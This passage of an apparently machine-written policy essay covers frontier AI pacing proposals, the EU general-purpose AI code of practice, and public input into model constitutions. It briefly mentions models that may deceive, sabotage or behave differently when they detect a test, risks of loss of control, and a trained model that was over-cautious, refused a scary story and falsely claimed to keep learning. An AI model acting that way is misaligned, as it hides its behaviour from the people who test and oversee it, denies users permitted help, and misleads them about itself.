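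### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI's employees had used their power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, and on 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies used theirs to ask for outside control. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the idea in a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

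The signatories asked for something no single company can supply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, disagree. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that the others will.

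The disagreement affects what kind of law would work. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers below show how good each result is for the company choosing.

| The company's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if the game is a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if the game is a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average. In the stag hunt, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so pacing is better whenever *p* is above two-thirds. Inspectors whom both companies trust could raise *p* past that point without any penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* even if the rival is certain to pace, so inspection alone can't help. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would help, because pacing would then be better whatever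 the rival does.

Landemore and Tang have a good case if the leaders of AI companies believe that a race could ruin everyone, including the winner. The companies' finances suggest that they expect the winner to profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while describing a possible market of $30 trillion. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to make AI that improves AI. Nobody knows which outcome the companies expect, but a law with penalties would work in either case.

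### Amodei's call and his plan

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to slow AI improvement. He proposed that they give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Altman agreed within hours and promised to let in outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

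Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not want the industry to police itself. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. Landemore and Tang add that evaluators hired by a company, who judge it by thresholds it wrote, can't reassure its rivals. They would have a citizens' assembly act as referee.

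Amodei's second essay partly answered this objection by proposing federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.
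- The government could block training that it considered too dangerous.

The wait is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. During the interval, evaluators could look for signs of deception or sabotage before the model could influence the next one. The fictional company in *AI 2027* gives up this opportunity by putting each new system straight to work on research. A company that adopted the delay alone could lose its whole lead in 90 days, but each company would lose much less if the law bound them all.

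Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, between a sixth and a quarter of the time Amodei wants the law to require. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment work, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called this "very substantial" given how close the companies are. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, dates the delay from November to January. Because these steps slow the company down, they are more convincing than a statement of principle, but Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes.

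Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026) also prefers pacing to a pause, but complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has worked out what pacing means or how to enforce it. For example, the waiting period requires someone to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last, and a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

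### Anthropic's bill and the objections to it

On 16 October, six weeks before Amodei's second essay, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

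Requiring the government to prove imminent catastrophe before it can overrule a developer would run into the Collingridge dilemma. Even Anthropic found it hard to judge whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. A government lawyer could hardly turn such uncertain evidence into proof of imminent catastrophe, so the state could seldom use its power in time. If the developer instead had to show that its model was safe enough, uncertainty would count against the developer. That would protect the public better but delay some harmless models.

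The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points but thinks that even the standard Anthropic sets for itself is far too low. The published plan is tougher than the leaked bill, but it is harder to say whether the criticism caused the change because Anthropic hasn't released a revised bill to compare with the first.

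Opponents of regulation also criticize the plan. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would use the law to serve its own interests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

The charge is plausible for audits and resident evaluators, which cost a rich company relatively little and could burden a small one unless the law exempted smaller developers, as California's does. It is not plausible for the waiting period, which would apply to companies that had just built a much stronger model, and so would mainly hold back the leaders while their rivals caught up. Anthropic would be among the companies with the most to lose.

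Regulatory capture is a greater danger when legislators write the legal definitions. If Anthropic's staff understand better than any official what counts as a dangerous training run, legislators may copy the company's definitions because they have no others. A government would need its own technical staff to avoid that.

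## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

EU legislators faced the same shortage of expertise when they wrote the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. They set out what AI developers must achieve and left much of the technical detail for later. For general-purpose models, most of that detail is now in a code of practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the companies it would govern.

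### How the Act can change

Ojanen and colleagues explain that the Commission's guidance for drafting EU laws recommends avoiding technical detail that would tie a law to one solution. The AI Act mostly follows this advice. For example, developers of the most advanced models must test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", so the requirement can cover better tests as researchers develop them. Where legislators wrote a number into the Act, they often let the Commission change it.

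The code of practice explains how a company can meet these broad duties. European standards bodies are supposed to eventually replace it with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The code gives weaker protection, because following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

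The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new AI system under a regulator's supervision. If the company follows the agreed plan in good faith, regulators will not fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, although it is still liable for any harm it causes. Sandboxes let officials learn about a product while few people are using it. This suits a hospital's diagnostic program better than a frontier model, which may have millions of users within days of its release. The Delphi panel's low rating of sandboxes makes more sense for frontier models.

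### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

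High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition changes as the technology advances. Under the Act, regulators also presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a fixed threshold that is a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53.

The experts who led the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter had assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies, according to a statement they published with the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the Act passed, but the experts cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, or add tests based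 on what a model can do.

### Drafting the code

On 30 July 2024, the European Commission (2024) invited AI developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to help draw up the code, giving them less than four weeks to apply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, checked who was eligible. It also ran a public consultation, which received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, according to *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (European Commission, 2024).

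The participants joined one or more of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The AI Office appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who led the groups and wrote the text. It required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

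According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs invited a "balanced set" of participants to speak at the meetings on the first draft, and everyone could respond through interactive tools. Participants also sent in 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The deadlines were short, which favoured organisations with their own policy staff. The chairs wrote that they had not had time to consider all the feedback on the first draft before they published the second.

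AI developers had an additional way to influence the text. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024) announced separate meetings where developers could talk directly with the chairs during each round of drafting. *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were among those invited to the first, on 23 October. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Other participants received only general minutes.

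The Commission's reason was that developers would have to follow the code. They also knew which tests were practical. But a civil society group could not easily rebut a claim about cost or feasibility if it saw only a summary of the discussion. The European Commission (2025) announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and companies that build on others' models to further discussions after the third draft. By then the chairs had moved discrimination off the list of risks that every developer had to assess.

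### Which risks developers must assess

The list of compulsory risks became shorter as the drafting went on.

| Draft | Time to comment | Compulsory risks | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | 14 days | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
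| Second, 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | The same, with automated AI research moved under "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Cyberattacks; weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final, 10 July 2025 | None | The same four | Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, then decide which are systemic |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included questions for participants about which risks to add and how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) put those images on a secondary list, which developers had to consider when looking for further systemic risks. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) placed discrimination alongside them on a list for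 "potential consideration". The chairs explained that the compulsory list should cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They thought other parts of the AI Act, and existing laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with the rest.

A group of civil society organisations and researchers objected in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They answered three arguments for the change:

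- The chairs wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that companies already used. The letter replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material.
- Some defenders of the draft said that these risks arise when somebody turns a model into a product. The signatories answered that the risks also depend on how the developer trains the model, and that the Act makes the developer responsible whatever duties fall on others.
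- The last argument was that a systemic risk must come from a model's advanced capabilities. The letter cited a protest by members of the European Parliament and the Spanish government, who had negotiated the Act and rejected so narrow a reading.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that the draft was inconsistent with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had also chaired and which treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks.

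The wording of the Act gives each side some support. Simple programs for sorting job applications can discriminate, so discrimination is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced models. But the legal definition names fundamental rights, and there would be little point in naming them if developers never had to examine risks to them.

The final text is a compromise. Developers must always assess the four compulsory risks. They must also compile a list of other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) then requires them to analyse the list and identify which of those risks are systemic.

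Suppose many recruitment firms use a model that ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. Under the first two drafts, its developer would have had to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the third, it could have ignored the subject. Critics got the duty to consider such harms restored in the final code, but the developer may still conclude that this risk is not systemic and so not assess it.

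### What companies and the public gained and lost

Developers won several other changes. The second draft included numerical targets, such as setting an unacceptable level for 100% of identified risks. The chairs removed all of these targets from the third draft. They had already dropped a requirement that the report a company sends to the AI Office match the one it used for its own decision. Respondents had called this requirement onerous and warned that company lawyers might start vetting research into dangerous capabilities. The concern is plausible, but the change also makes it easier for a company to give regulators a more polished account than its executives saw.

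The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive details removed. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing risk, and the final text kept that condition. The chairs said the Act required this change, while acknowledging that publication was already common in the industry. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks in any case.

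Some developers thought the code still required too much. Hugging Face complained in *EU AI Act* that the list of compulsory risks would exclude small companies and researchers from developing the technology. The chairs replied that only a few companies would have to follow the chapter and that smaller ones could comply in simpler ways. This is a good answer as long as few models exceed the computing threshold. The complaint will become more convincing if computing power gets cheaper and the Commission does not change the threshold.

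### What signatories must do

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Parts of this process resemble anticipatory governance, because signatories have to write scenarios of how each risk could cause harm and estimate when they will build a model that reaches the next level of risk.

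| Duty | How far current methods allow it |
|---|---|
| Write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review it at least once a year | Companies can do this now |
| Name the people responsible for each risk | Companies can do this now |
| Estimate when a model will reach the next level of risk | Forecasters disagree widely and have made large errors |
| Test what the model can do | Written tests are quick, but they can overstate how much the model would help someone in a laboratory |
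| Test whether developers could lose control of the model | A model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, or how often safeguards would fail |
| Report serious incidents | Reporting is easy, but a company first has to notice the incident |

According to the code's opening principles, finding the best safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". The principles also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a risk. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to use at least the state of the art in many cases. This standard keeps the rules from going out of date, but it does not make the best available tests reliable. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological weapons risk, it could not say in advance which results would be conclusive.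 A regulator checking that assessment would face the same difficulty.

Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The second draft had aimed, where possible, for a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have let regulators see when one company was accepting more risk than another. Under the final text, each company must instead describe and justify its criteria. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it may answer that they do not. Singhal's objection that developers decide which risks are tolerable therefore applies to the code too, although developers must now explain their decision to an authority with legal powers.

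The Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Those authorities need not be in the country where the harm occurred, and the duty does not require developers to tell the victim. SB 53 has the same gap. Even if the Act's reporting duty had covered the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, Services Australia might not have learned of it any sooner.

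### Who signed, and what enforcement there has been

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the Act's legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by the time those duties took effect on 2 August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, although Chinese developers make many of the best models that anyone can download.

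In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to judge how firmly officials will use these powers.

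OpenAI dropped the risk of manipulation from its own framework in 2025 but covered it again in its 2026 framework, which it wrote partly to show how it follows the code. This is the best evidence that the code has changed anything. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* had called the code's fixed list an advance on existing practice because it requires companies to consider particular kinds of risk. The OpenAI case supports this view, although a new section in a framework does not prove that the company's models manipulate people less.

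Whether enforcement goes further depends partly on staffing. The chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. It also recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical specialists well above normal government rates and recruits them in person in California. It criticised the AI Office for having nobody assigned to follow the frontier of AI research, because its staff were always working to urgent deadlines, and proposed a foresight unit. The Delphi panel had likewise rated resources for enforcement above flexible wording.

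### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Ojanen and colleagues describe it as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition, and as a sign that the Act's claim to be future-proof was already weakening.

The main proposed change to the AI Act concerned "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the harmonised standards that would explain how to comply were late. The Commission proposed to delay the rules until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the latest date would be August 2028. The Commission also proposed an EU-level sandbox. The proposal did not change the main duties in the Safety and Security chapter.

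The delay shows that when legislators leave detail for later, they can pass a law on time and still find that nobody is ready to apply it. It also weakens the chairs' case for taking discrimination off the compulsory list. They had argued that other parts of the AI Act dealt with discrimination better, but the Commission then proposed to postpone those rules. Data protection and equality law still cover some of the same harms. But a rejected job applicant who relies on those laws usually has to discover the discrimination and complain, whereas the high-risk rules would make companies look for it beforehand.

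### How much power participants had

Most of the organisations that helped to draw up the code count as "included" on the four-step scale of participation, because their written comments could alter the text and sometimes did. For example, the chairs restored the name "loss of control" because respondents found it clearer than "loss of human oversight". Participants who only answered the chairs' poll questions count as "consulted". Only the chairs decided the final wording, and the Commission and member states judged whether the code was adequate.

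AI developers were also formally only included, but they had more influence than the other participants. They met the chairs separately, and they could refuse to sign the code. In their letter, civil society groups feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that more companies would accept it. The Commission could limit this pressure because it could impose common rules if the code proved inadequate. Civil society groups had no similar threat, so their best chance was to persuade politicians, as they tried to do over fundamental rights.

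Members of the public who belonged to no organisation had almost no part in the drafting. They could respond to the first consultation, and their elected representatives followed the process, but the AI Office did not recruit ordinary residents to the working groups. The finished code encourages companies to involve "expert or lay representatives" of civil society when they study a model's effects, but lets the companies decide whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

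## Public input into the rules that models follow

Ordinary residents had almost no part in drafting the EU code, but two AI companies have asked members of the public about the narrower question of what rules a language model should follow. Anthropic puts these rules in a constitution, a written set of principles it uses to train a model and judge its answers. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Company staff normally write the rules, which affect how a model responds to someone who asks about an illness, an election or a religion.

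In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model writes two answers to the same prompt. A second model picks the answer that better fits a principle in a document called the constitution, and Anthropic trains the first model to give more answers like it. In an older method, hired workers compare the answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the workers' unexplained choices. Because the principles are in plain English, people with no technical training can also write them.

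### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help direct new technology, asked a group of Americans to contribute to the rules an AI model follows. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. It admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. In earlier trials without this filter, participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

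Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But people can hear of a product without reading or talking about it. The sample probably left out many people who will encounter AI at a hospital or a benefits office but otherwise take no interest in it.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they could not discuss the statements with one another.

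The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, along with statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a shorter account from October 2023, mentions another deleted statement, which would have kept AI from people with a criminal record. That proposal was about who may use the product, whereas participants could influence only the model's answers, not Anthropic's own conduct.

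### Ranking statements by agreement across groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups based on how similarly they vote, and here it found two. The organisers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus" rather than its overall popularity. This score is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees, so it is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

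Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200. Statement A is "The AI should refuse to write jokes about religion", and statement B is "The AI should avoid jokes that mock believers".

| Statement | Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (720 people) | 20% (40 people) | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| B | 70% (560 people) | 65% (130 people) | 69% | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 |

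A wins a simple vote by seven percentage points, but B has a much higher product because the smaller group mostly rejects A. Raising a group's support by one percentage point takes two more people in the small group and eight in the large one.

In the exercise, the lowest product of the two groups' agreement rates for any statement included in the constitution was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85% in each. A statement failed if fewer than 72.3% of either group agreed, even if the other group was unanimous. This largely answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which welcomes the experiment but describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

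However, the method protects only the groups it finds. Blind people, for example, might vote like everyone else on most statements and be spread across both groups, so their opposition to a particular rule would hardly lower its score. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their analysis doesn't show whether this happened.

### What the public wrote

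The organisers took the 95 highest-ranked ideas from the public, to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, and the two shared about half of their concepts.

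The public put more emphasis than Anthropic's staff on objectivity, on presenting all sides of an issue and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also asked more often for good behaviour, whereas the staff had concentrated on forbidding bad behaviour. Some of the public's principles, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", give a grader very little guidance.

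Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, while the public's had none. The organisers included respect for non-Western perspectives in their starting statements, but it did not make the final list. An American panel may give less thought to people abroad, many of whom also use the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the world's population.

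The ranking also removed disagreements that a constitution might need to settle. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The ranking excluded both because the two groups disagreed about them. A method that rewards agreement tends to leave out divisive questions, where it matters most who decides. The organisers also left the model to decide, without guidance, what to do when two principles conflict.

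### Training and testing the public model

Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The first attempts were over-cautious, answering "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful answers. Anthropic doubted that the team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. A public body repeating the exercise would face the same difficulty.

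| Test | Model with the public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from people's comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| BBQ, a test of social stereotypes | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine |
| Similarity to the opinions of US political groups | 2–3 percentage points lower for every group | Higher for every group |

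Training on the public constitution caused no measurable loss of ability. It also reduced bias, and disability was among the categories where bias fell most, which fits the public's interest in accessibility, but Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small". Landemore cites the result as evidence that public input can make a model better. The result shows that people outside the company thought of something its staff had neglected, which is Fiorino's second reason for participation. But the improvement came from the principles, and Anthropic's staff could have achieved it by writing the same ones.

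The last row of the table may seem surprising for a model trained on public input. Huang and colleagues think the public's emphasis on impartiality led the model to decline more political questions, and a refusal doesn't match anyone's opinion. The model answered questions about factual controversies more readily. For example, it explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model replied that it had no view.

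Some of the public's principles also had side effects, which showed up in individual answers. One principle is to prefer the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused to write a scary story. Another is to prefer responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said that it was constantly improving, while the other model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. The people who voted for these statements probably did not intend either result. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, so that they can see a rule's effects before they endorse it.

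None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely models follow specific principles. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the public exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

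### OpenAI's grants and the Recursive Public

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments through *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and ultimately decides. The grants did not meet the last part of that definition, because OpenAI said the results were not intended to bind it, "at least for now". It also told applicants that developing better methods mattered more than the answers they produced.

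Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the ten winners had about three months to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 people and publish a report. *OpenAI x DFT*, for example, describes a trial in which 500 Americans considered how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about abortion. The team combined the participants' moral intuitions into a "moral graph" that developers could use in training.

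OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the teams it funded learned. Many found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single vote is an unreliable basis for a lasting rule. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team wrote guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccines. But every session it held included a few people who thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

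Another grant paid for the Recursive Public, a project by the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese group that runs public consultations. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones et al., 2023) reports on three online discussions held on Polis. The team called the project "recursive" because the results of one discussion were supposed to feed into the next.

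| Participants | Subject | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 528 people, from an open international call | Priorities for governing AI | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| 212 people in Taiwan | Whether AI should follow universal principles or local culture on human rights | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
| 327 young people from many countries | The same question | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

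The figure of 307 statements comes from the international group, where 52% of participants lived in the UK, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men. Many of the statements were also hard to oppose. One, on the need to educate people about AI's benefits and limitations, won by 77 votes to 3.

The young people had a harder question. They voted 195 to 74 against the idea that ChatGPT should obey a country's laws even where those laws violate human rights, but 144 to 106 for it to reflect religious traditions in very religious countries. Devine and colleagues conclude that people who agree on broad priorities may disagree about specific decisions. That is probably right, but the table does not isolate the effect of the question, because different people answered each one. The Taiwanese participants and the young people discussed the same question and reached very different levels of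 agreement, so the choice of participants, or the statements they happened to write, also matters.

vTaiwan's process has usually ended in Taiwan's parliament, but the pilot had no comparable final stage. Its results went to OpenAI, which had no duty to act on them. Devine and colleagues recommended connecting future discussions to outcomes that matter to participants. Landemore, who advised the company on the grants, complains that they never led to anything close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

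### What OpenAI adopted and refused

The grants led to a team inside OpenAI that later compared public opinion with the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each looked at five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec.

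OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure could overstate support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, and the model may have favored answers that people generally like, whatever the document required. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

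Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps that condition but allows content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a particular politician or party. This makes it clear that a campaign volunteer could ask for a leaflet supporting one candidate.

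OpenAI turned down two other proposals, at least for now. Many participants wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already planned to allow this but postponed it to do more research and work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and notes that the company keeps final authority.

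The amendment clarifies an existing policy, whereas the proposal on tailored content would have reversed one. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to its higher-ranking rules. The amendment is evidence that public input changed the wording of the Model Spec, but not that it can overturn a principle the company wants to keep. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final amendments matched what they had meant.

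In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released *CoVal*, a dataset that pairs contested prompts with criteria written by the public. Scores based on these criteria predicted held-out human rankings and revealed differences in behaviour among the GPT-5 models. Outsiders could use such data to check whether a new model is closer to public preferences than the last one, but they would have no way to make OpenAI act on the results.

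### Claude's 2026 constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that same month. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public. Anthropic had shown in 2023 that it could train a model on principles from the public, and its reach had grown greatly since then. Over one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

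The interviews reached about 80 times as many people as the 2023 experiment, but gave them less power over the rules. A person who tells an interviewer that AI helps with a small business has given useful information but hasn't commented on any rule. The interviews also covered only people who use Claude, so they missed anyone who avoids AI or encounters it only when other people use it to make decisions.

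Landemore wants Anthropic to open the next revision to the public through a worldwide consultation on the largest AI platforms. AI models would combine the answers into a first draft, which people would later correct through slower deliberation. She admits that the models could distort the result. When The Economist compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries, the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in any country, and they tended to compress the range of human opinion. OpenAI's study has a similar weakness, because an OpenAI model judged how far the public agreed with the company's rules.

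### The charge of participation-washing

Participation-washing means presenting an exercise as sharing power with participants when it gives them little or none. OpenAI named it as a danger when it announced the grants. The four levels of participation help to judge whether an exercise fits this description.

| Exercise | What participants could do | Who had the last word | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
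| Collective Constitutional AI, for the research model | Write principles and vote on them | The organisers, who moderated, selected and reworded | Collaborating |
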